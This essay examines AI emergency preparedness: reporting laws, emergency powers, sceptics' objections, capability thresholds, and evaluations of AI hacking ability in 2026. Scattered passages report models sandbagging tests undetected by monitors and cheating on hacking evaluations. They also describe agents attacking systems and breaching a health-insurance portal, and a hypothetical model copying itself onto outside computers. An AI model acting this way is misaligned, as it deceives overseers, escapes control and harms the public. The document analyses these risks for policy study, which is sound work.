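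*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes this as a foundation that still needs much technical work. China's AI rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. Zhang and colleagues propose requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and adopt policies with capability thresholds. They compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes and say they focus less on fire escapes. The proposal would mainly strengthen the first two phases, so China would still have to work out how to contain a model that had escaped.

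European and American rules focus on reporting. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, gives companies two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

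A short reporting deadline helps only if the reporting period starts early enough. Gomez and colleagues point out that under the California law, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or damage to property. The AI Act also requires harm to have occurred in most cases. California makes one exception, for a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls. A developer could therefore discover that its most dangerous model had been stolen and have no duty under these provisions to tell anyone until the theft caused harm.

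### Why a duty to report is not a power to respond

Even a prompt report gives officials only information, not the experts, legal orders or foreign contacts they need to act on it. Suppose a developer tells the California authorities that its model has copied itself onto rented computers in three countries. Someone has to verify this, find out which cloud companies own the computers and make them cut the model off. If two of the companies are abroad, where California has no authority, another government has to act as well.

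Mengesha and colleagues criticize the laws in the EU, California and New York for assuming that whoever receives a report can trace the cause, contain the incident and repair the damage, without specifying how. The laws are still useful because reports can reveal a pattern and help other companies avoid the same failure, but a government could mistake the laws for a response plan.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have one government agency both receive incident reports and respond to them. After an incident, the agency would coordinate emergency containment where appropriate. It would then have the authority to investigate the cause, including extensive access to the AI system involved.

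In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, concluded that the British government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis. It recommended a law that would require companies to report serious incidents, according to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary published by the law firm Burges Salmon. The law would also give ministers emergency powers to demand information, direct companies' actions and restrict access to models.

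A year later, on 12 October 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that the government would use frontier models to find weaknesses in its own systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A central monitoring service had already helped cut the time needed to fix such weaknesses from 50 days to eight. AISI and two other public bodies would develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents, and ministers would amend a cybersecurity bill to cover loss of control and near-miss reporting. Later that month, the government promised AISI another £120 million and set aside £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

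The money and the repairs should make Britain better at detecting threats and harder to attack, but they do not give ministers the powers that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience recommended. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology policy, told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the October announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Polo added that any reporting duty might apply only to the operators of essential services and not to AI companies. Because these operators are the likely victims, the government might not learn that a model is dangerous until one of them, such as a hospital, reports that the model has harmed it.

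*AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an October 2026 Axios story, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said that it runs exercises on a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

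According to Axios, this planning includes tests of worst-case scenarios but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The companies do not expect regulation to pass now, and they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after the first disaster. Legislators will need technical advice at that point, but the companies advising them would have a large financial interest in what Congress decides.

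A company can practise shutting down its own model without outside help, but this doesn't test whether a government would understand its warning or whether officials could make a rival or a cloud company act on it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience therefore wanted regular tests of national readiness that include the leading AI companies.

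## The case against emergency plans

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants British ministers to have emergency powers over AI companies. Critics of such plans worry about how officials would use those powers, and many doubt that the emergency is as near as the planners believe.

### Powers that outlast the crisis

In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepted that AI might in rare cases cause a disaster that requires a state governor to act at once. But it feared that officials would invoke emergency powers before any emergency existed, because so many people were frightened of AI. In a poll it cited, 17 per cent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46 per cent thought this moderately or significantly likely.

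American state laws make it easy to use emergency powers early. Legislators wrote many of these laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, and often defined a disaster broadly enough to cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. A governor who declares a disaster can often suspend regulations, restrict people's movements and take over private property. A governor alarmed by a new AI model might use such a law to seize a data centre, even though the legislature that passed it had never considered AI.

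The institute's evidence comes from COVID-19. A 1945 law let Michigan's governor extend a state of emergency indefinitely, until the state's Supreme Court struck the law down during the pandemic. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and legislatures in Kentucky, Ohio and elsewhere passed their own limits. The institute thinks these reforms were needlessly partisan because they came after governors had used the powers. The cases show that some laws set no clear end to an emergency, but they are weaker evidence of abuse, since the institute does not identify an order that did more harm than good.

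The Cato Institute therefore wants legislatures to write the rules for an AI emergency now, before anyone is tempted to abuse the powers. Its proposals amount to four reforms:

1. A governor could declare an emergency only on objective findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a company's own unchecked warning would not be enough.
2. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days.
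3. Each declaration would run for a fixed term, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence.
4. The law would list the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, such as commandeering property or suspending unrelated laws.

These rules would supply much of a contingency plan, including a trigger, a decision-maker and a list of powers. They also resemble the contingency powers that Wilkinson and colleagues propose.

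But limits on emergency powers can also go too far. Schwab (2026) argues in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* that most state reforms after COVID-19 did. Schwab distinguishes "principled constraints", which make governors more accountable but leave them able to respond, from "structural disablements", which paralyse the response. Chachko and Linos, in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, also defend wider use of emergency powers, under a framework they describe as restrictive.

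Most of the institute's reforms are principled constraints by Schwab's standard, because they let a governor act first and justify the action to the legislature within two weeks. But requiring independent findings could be disabling. If a model is copying itself out of a company's computers, only the company may know, and a governor who has to wait for outside experts could lose the hours in which a shutdown would work. A state could let a company's warning justify a declaration for a day or two while experts check it. The experts would need staff, practice and access to the company's systems beforehand, and someone would have to pay for these even in years without an emergency. The legislature would also have to decide whether ordering a company to switch off a data centre counts as commandeering its property.

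### Alarms about open models

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, worries that frightened officials will restrict useful research. In April 2026, the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, people were already warning about an open-weight model with the same abilities. Lambert replied in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that similar warnings had followed OpenAI's decision to withhold the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and its release of GPT-4 in 2023. Many people had expected disinformation to make open release unacceptable at some point between those two models, but the alarm passed both times.

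Lambert thought the people raising the new alarm were using a specific danger, hacking, to argue against open models in general. They also overlooked what an attacker needs besides the weights. Mythos probably depends on specialised software tools, and Lambert guessed that a model of its size might need about 100 H100 chips, costing around $10,000 a day. Far fewer people can afford that than can download the weights. Organised criminals may be able to, though, since a single $1 million ransom would pay for 100 days of computing.

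A general ban would also have drawbacks. Lambert expects that a country that imposed one would quickly lose its influence over the technology to whichever country kept building the best open models. Everyone else would have to rely on one private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure. Defenders would also lose a tool. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a July 2026 letter published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the guardrails on other closed models hindered the defence, and an open model helped instead.

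Competition is another reason for suspicion. Lawfare relayed a claim that leading AI companies or their allies lobby the Trump administration every three to five months to ban open-weight models. The claim comes from one unnamed source, but these companies would plainly gain if their free competitors disappeared.

Lambert's April essay was more cautious than its title. Lambert accepted that hacking was a more tangible danger than those feared earlier, and that it might make releasing models above some level of ability "morally grey". If open models kept pace and Mythos did little to help defenders, Lambert was willing to consider monitoring specific capabilities and, if necessary, regulating them.

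Lambert made the claim he later reconsidered in a bolder post in the autumn, when GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month with little visible damage. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a new level of risk. A wave of serious software flaws followed in October.

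On 30 October, Lambert (2026) took back the word "fine" in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He wrote that it understates the coming disruption for anyone who had not already expected a turbulent period. He also thought he should have given more credit to the people in AI safety who had discussed that prospect reasonably.

He "largely" stands by the post, though he is nervous about it and notes that he is not a cybersecurity expert. He still considers some of the April warnings exaggerated, including a podcast host's prediction of "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos. He writes that the chaos has so far affected only people who run large digital products. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a website that could steal files from anyone who opened it in the Firefox browser, but a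 criminal would still have to get victims to open such a site.

Past false alarms are weak evidence about Mythos, because neither GPT-2 nor GPT-4 could have taken over AISI's simulated company network. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* traces some of the doubts about Mythos to tests of an earlier version and to tests that were too easy to separate the best models. Even Z.ai, which releases its weights publicly, thought GLM-5.3's hacking ability was serious enough to justify a short delay in release. Waiting for proof of harm is also riskier when weights are public, because nobody can recall them.

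Leicht and Phillips-Robins agree with Lambert that arbitrary restrictions would damage the industry and do little for safety, but they support planning because they think a government without a plan is more likely to impose such restrictions. If officials have no tests for open models, no standards for release and no defences against misuse, security agencies can easily persuade political leaders that a ban is the only choice. These agencies tend towards secrecy, so companies and the public might be unable to challenge the evidence. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for developers to prove models safe before release, as drug makers must with new medicines. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, to develop tests for open models now.

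When the US government banned access to Mythos in June, it already had a review process, but that process was less than two weeks old. Leicht and Phillips-Robins can argue that such a new and voluntary process gave officials no standards to apply. A sceptic can argue that officials used a power whose legal basis was disputed, and that a plan making the power clearly legal would make the next ban easier. Both points are reasonable. Tests and release standards prepared in advance give officials an alternative to a ban, but a broad new power to block releases does not.

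### Slow effects and ordinary defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think ordinary improvements in resilience would do more good than plans for catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without making existing institutions useless.

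*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between what a model can do and the effects it has. Before a model has large effects, companies have to turn it into reliable products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says this will take decades, not months or years. His earlier slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give the example of radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. If effects arrive this slowly, institutions have time to adjust.

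Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that attackers can cause harm without waiting for slow organisations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse depends on defenders keeping up. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have worked at a superhuman scale for years, and anyone could download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to the systems being tested. At first, 15-year-olds brought down major shopping websites, but the remedy was better software and faster repairs, not limits on who could use a computer. In biology, an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can act on each.

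The same essay contrasts resilience with "extraordinary" interventions, which have up to three features. They restrict people because of harms that have not yet occurred, they burden people who are not directly responsible, and they bypass normal government, for example through emergency declarations. Measures with more of these features need stronger justification. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later lifted the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. Narayanan adds that restricting access to AI makes any eventual shock more sudden, because society has had less practice coping.

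The incidents of 2026 changed some of Kapoor and Narayanan's views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admitted in September that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly hacking ability could improve. They now call for urgent action on AI-enabled cyberattacks and want companies to be liable for what their agents do. But they think the incidents support their view that danger grows gradually. OpenAI's agents attracted wide attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, so companies and governments had a chance to react.

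*A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, a statement of 5 October, calls warnings of human extinction sincere but wrong. It treats AI as an amplifier of risks that society already faces, and agrees that governments spend far too little on them. In 2019, a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The report estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. Governments did not prepare adequately, and even after COVID-19 they funded only a fraction of what was needed.

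This history is the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, because the ordinary policymaking they rely on did not provide even that small sum. They themselves suspect that voters reward disaster relief more than preparation, and they think the US government is bad at work that involves many agencies and Congress, as resilience does. If they are right, officials need a plan for a crisis in which the defences are missing, especially a biological attack.

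Resilience also does not cover every task. A hospital with good backups will recover sooner from an attack, but it cannot order a cloud company to disconnect the agents attacking it.

### What a consistent sceptic could accept

Sceptics could accept most of the proposals from Toner and from Bernardi and colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend screening DNA orders, rewarding people who report software flaws, and using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. DNA screening has two of the three features of an extraordinary intervention, because it burdens sellers and does so before any attack has happened, but the burden is modest.

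Critics of emergency plans could also accept much of the general preparation for crises, such as naming a lead agency and holding exercises, because these steps restrict nobody. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the recent testing failures on faulty test environments that old cybersecurity standards would have prevented, but suggests that Congress could require companies to report incidents. The Cato Institute would allow emergency powers that are narrow and expire.

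Voluntary thresholds and staged access should also be acceptable, since a developer that holds back its own model restricts only itself. Narayanan and Kapoor consider voluntary government tests before release a mild measure that could give defenders time. A joint pause is harder to accept for anyone worried about competition, because an agreement among the largest companies to slow down could protect them from smaller rivals.

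The sharpest disagreement is with MIRI's researchers. Their limits on owning chips and publishing research would restrict many people who had done nothing wrong, to prevent a harm that has not occurred. A treaty approved by legislatures would at least follow the normal process of government. Narayanan and Kapoor consider existing export controls on chips a modest measure, but doubt that the controls can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (November 2026) takes a similar view of remedies, arguing that new risks usually resemble old ones and call for less sweeping measures than people who predict catastrophe suppose.

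### What would count against the sceptics

Lambert contrasts a world in which technology companies have to work much harder on security with one in which "public infrastructure is actually going down". His judgement that people can muddle through would look wrong if attackers with open-weight models repeatedly cut off power or water, or closed hospitals for long periods. Months without such attacks would support that judgement only weakly, since attackers also need time to learn to use a new model.

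Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be much weaker if a major disaster happened without smaller incidents beforehand, or if AI agents learned to hide their actions well. It would also be much weaker if there were evidence that AI can guide amateurs through the practical work of making a pathogen, because the two researchers' confidence about biology depends on that work remaining difficult. Others can look for this evidence before a criminal succeeds, by watching novices attempt harmless versions of the same laboratory tasks.

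The relevant evidence on emergency powers is how limited powers work in practice. If states adopted rules like the Cato Institute's and governors gave up their powers on time, there would be much less reason to fear that such powers never end. If officials lost critical hours waiting for an independent finding, the limits would be too strict. An exercise could reveal such a delay before a real emergency did.

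## How much warning there is, and whether it is used

Developers set thresholds on the assumption that tests will reveal a dangerous ability before anyone can use it to do harm, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect small failures to come before large ones. If both expectations hold, governments can often wait for evidence before they spend money or restrict anyone. Hacking is a good area in which to check these expectations, because many organisations test AI systems for it and officials had to decide in 2026 how to respond to the results.

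### What a test can and cannot show

A test in which a model breaks into a computer system shows that the model can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that no test can set an upper limit on what a model can do, because a model that fails may still have the ability. The testers may have given it poor tools, described the task badly or stopped too early. On one benchmark, the model GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of the software flaws of a common type. When researchers gave it better supporting software, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

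A model's failure is also weak evidence of inability when testers can do only a few runs. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing an attack on each run. It will fail ten runs in a row about 60 per cent of the time, and the testers may conclude that it cannot do the attack. A criminal who runs it 100 times has a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing power changes how capable a model appears and how fast the field seems to be advancing.

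A model might also deliberately do badly on a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this without the company's monitors noticing. The researchers had told the model to evade the monitors, so this is evidence of its ability rather than its tendencies. Successes also need checking, because AISI found cheating in all its hacking evaluations, and a model that takes a short cut to the answer scores higher than its hacking ability warrants.

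Barnett and Thiergart think tests can be useful against misuse, because testers only have to find what an attacker could find. Testers can keep ahead of amateurs by using versions of the model without refusal training. This advantage disappears once attackers have the weights, and it doesn't help with a model that acts on its own, which might use abilities that no tester brought out.

### Early signs

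Developers look for weaker "precursor" abilities to get warning before a dangerous ability appears. Barnett and Thiergart object that this warning may not come. One improvement in training could produce the precursor and the dangerous ability together, or both could appear between two scheduled tests.

There was a precursor for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), in February 2026 the company released the first model it treated as "High" in hacking ability, and on 1 September it announced that Astra had reached "Critical", the next level up. This gap of about half a year is a rough estimate of W, but in February nobody could tell whether it would be six months or two years. Several developers had already announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that further tests might show the models had crossed a threshold, according to the *International AI Safety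 Report 2026* (2026).

Success on a long attack can also appear suddenly when the underlying skill improves smoothly. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the chance of completing an attack, P, by multiplying the chances of completing each stage:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

where each p is the chance of completing that stage if all the earlier ones have succeeded. In an attack with 32 steps, a model that manages each step 90 per cent of the time finishes about 3 per cent of its runs. At 95 per cent per step it finishes 19 per cent, and at 98 per cent it finishes 52 per cent. A test that counts only finished attacks would barely register the first model and would then show an apparent leap.

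Counting the steps a model completes gives earlier notice than counting only full successes. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview on its 32-step simulation, the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and sometimes finished. Anyone tracking the steps could see that models were getting closer to finishing, but not how soon one would.

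### A jump ahead of the trend

Part of the change in 2026 was a real jump in AI hacking ability. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. In June it estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

A planner who trusted the trend would have expected a model as good as Mythos Preview around November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027. The model arrived in April 2026, so a defence timed for the November forecast would have been about seven months late.

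The estimate mostly concerns exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Companies recorded a far larger number of serious flaws that spring, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. The maintainers of curl, one of the world's most heavily audited pieces of software, had already checked it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

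Earlier models therefore seem to have already been good at finding flaws. No public benchmark was hard enough to measure this ability in the best models, so testers may have missed the point at which it became dangerous. Even for exploit development, some of the tests that most clearly showed the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out only after people had begun to compare the two.

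### AISI's simulated networks

AISI has published results on three simulated networks since April. The Last Ones is the small, poorly defended company network with 32 steps, and Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system. Zero Energy, the newest, imitates a well-protected company.

| Network | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | none |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
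| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version tested | none |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | none |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the scores for the later version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones. It credits GPT-5.5 with three successes on that network, while earlier reports had given it two. By Epoch AI's account, Anthropic had given the later, stronger version of Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners on 7 April, so AISI's first published scores seem to describe a weaker model than the one already in use. The first version's failure on Cooling Tower was also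 misleading, because it got stuck on ordinary office systems, so its skill with industrial equipment went untested. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI saw GPT-5.5's results as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy network with help from the security company SpecterOps. The network belongs to a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research, and it has separate systems for the office, the network's managers and the researchers. The models had to obtain a password credential for the main administrator's account in the research systems. They received no login details or hints. AISI had planted a route to the goal in its earlier networks but did not plant one in Zero Energy.

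AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest updates. An error in the network's router let the models disguise their traffic as internal and reach protected machines without first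 breaking in. The result shows what these models can do once they have a foothold in a network that nobody is actively defending.

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

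A graded test shows a less abrupt change between the same two generations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 hacking challenges (15 per cent) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38 per cent), while the success rate on Zero Energy rose from 0 to 100 per cent. Planners who want early notice should prefer tests that give partial credit.

AISI did not expect the result, having predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI raised its forecasts of hacking ability throughout the year and progress still exceeded them. One difficulty is that progress has accelerated. AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling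 every eight months. By February 2026 the figure was under five months, and later models have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Doubling every five months increases the length more than fivefold in a year, compared with almost threefold at the earlier rate.

AISI published the Zero Energy result three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. On this test alone, W was negative, and any earlier warning had to come from OpenAI's own tests.

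### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

A model is "Critical" under OpenAI's framework if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. A model is also "Critical" if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

In August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra met this standard. The company then tested it on 20 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. During this testing, the model also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that, when a well-protected browser opened a file, escaped the browser's defences and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first "Critical" model.

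By then OpenAI had spent several weeks on safeguards. After its two-week pause in July and August, it held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the largest on 28 August under stricter security rules. It trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and added monitoring that can stop the model when it exceeds its instructions. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI released the model on 3 September.

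This is the clearest case in 2026 of a warning that led to orderly action. OpenAI had defined the threshold in advance and delayed parts of its work when it could no longer show that the model was below it. The main weakness is that OpenAI also judged whether the safeguards were good enough. In its own tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters back up the refusals. AISI's result on Zero Energy doesn't show how well any of these protections work, because AISI had disabled them.

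### Thresholds that do not match

Another developer with the same model might have had no threshold to cross. Anterola and colleagues found that neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent to OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. Anthropic's policy has no hacking threshold at all. Google DeepMind's single threshold describes roughly the same harm as OpenAI's lower one, "High", but it depends on whether a model adds severe expected harm, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. A model could therefore reach "High" at OpenAI without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold.

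The individual thresholds also have problems. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) objects that most policies compare a new model with existing AI models rather than with what people could do without AI. Each model may then seem only slightly more dangerous than the last while the total danger keeps growing. Many policies also don't specify whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert, which makes a large difference in hacking.

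Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum based on expected harm. They calculate the yearly damage from each type of attack using the formula from the hospital example, subtract the damage that would have occurred without AI, and add up the results. They multiply the total by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights.

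This would let an auditor compare companies, but the inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised the total by 1 per cent would do $5 billion of damage, far too little to detect when the estimate is this uncertain. The threshold would therefore have to be based on a calculation, and Anterola and colleagues describe the values in theirs as illustrative.

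For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any number. Developers' published test results do not supply the missing evidence. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a review in which none of the developers' reports on their models met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. The warnings available to outsiders are therefore hardest to compare for a danger whose defences take especially long to build.

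A threshold for automated AI research was easier to define. Anterola and colleagues propose one based on how fast AI is progressing, which is compatible with all three companies' wording.

### What Washington did with the warning

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, companies with early access warned that such a model could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, and American officials began to consider restrictions. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access through Project Glasswing, but the government stopped it.

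President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. Several technology executives had reportedly objected, and Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). He signed a narrower version on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it three days later as *Executive Order 14409* (2026).

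The order asked agencies to design a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government early access to new models. Access would last up to 30 days before the developer gave the model to other trusted partners, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. The agencies had until 1 August to design the arrangement (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). The order also expressly ruled out any intention to create compulsory licensing, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

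Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to Mythos or another new model, Claude Fable 5, anywhere in the world. The department used a power under export control law to impose this requirement on a single firm. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented.

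Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone, including Americans. The government did not publish the letter, but Anthropic said the letter cited "national security authorities", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The reported concern was that users could bypass the models' safeguards (Asokan, 2026, *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*). Anthropic replied that many openly available models had the same weakness.

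The government also kept OpenAI from releasing its GPT-5.6 models to the public because it feared similar hacking risks. Leicht writes that officials had no clear legal authority to decide on releases, but that developers complied because they feared something worse and were increasingly worried about their own models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, after 18 days. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to a new evaluation of the two models' "diversion risks", meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong people. Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Officials lifted the restriction on OpenAI at about the same time.

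The administration later declined to publish the voluntary framework that the June order called for, so outsiders could not see what standards it would apply next time. On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. Clayton's appointment bears out one of Leicht's worries, that control of AI policy would move from civilian agencies to the intelligence services.

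### A breach in June, a notification in September

The American government at least knew about Mythos from the start. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

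A legal duty to report would help prevent a delay of this kind if the company knew about the breach and did not tell anyone. If it did not know, a 24-hour deadline would make no difference, because the period would not start until someone noticed the breach. The remedy would then be for the developer to monitor its agents better, and for governments to better monitor the public systems they run.

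The harm in this case was small. But three months is longer than the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and Washington's withdrawal of the export controls. A government that heard this late about a more serious breach would have lost its chance to contain it.

### Whether improvisation was good enough

Officials arguably did use the warning they had. They restricted the new Anthropic models within three days of the release of Mythos 5, the company improved its safeguards, and the restriction ended in under three weeks. GPT-5.5 had come out that spring without causing a catastrophe, as sceptics pointed out to those alarmed by Mythos. A detailed plan written in 2025 would probably have relied on forecasts that turned out to be wrong, whereas officials who improvise can at least respond to the actual model.

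The main objection is that officials had time to prepare and made little use of it. The Commerce Department sent its letter 66 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By then the government had issued an order that disclaimed licensing and had set an August deadline for a voluntary procedure. It then used an export law to deal with a weakness in safeguards, and as a result American users lost access too. It is also unclear what the ban achieved. Anthropic added safeguards, but officials might have obtained them by asking, and nobody has shown that the ban prevented an attack.

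Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that Mythos was an easy case because software makers could repair their products quickly, and because Anthropic was an American company that still controlled its model and was willing to cooperate. Leicht writes that a demonstration of filters that block dangerous requests eventually satisfied officials about Fable 5. The same assurance would be worthless for an open-weight model, and 18 days would be far too short to prepare for a biological threat.

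Improvisation may also reduce the warning that governments receive. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that officials will act on whatever they happen to notice, which rewards developers who conceal what they find. The June ban gave developers another reason to keep quiet. But Leicht thinks the episode taught developers never to release a frontier model without consulting officials first, which would give governments earlier warning. Both effects are plausible, and the events of 2026 do not show which is stronger.

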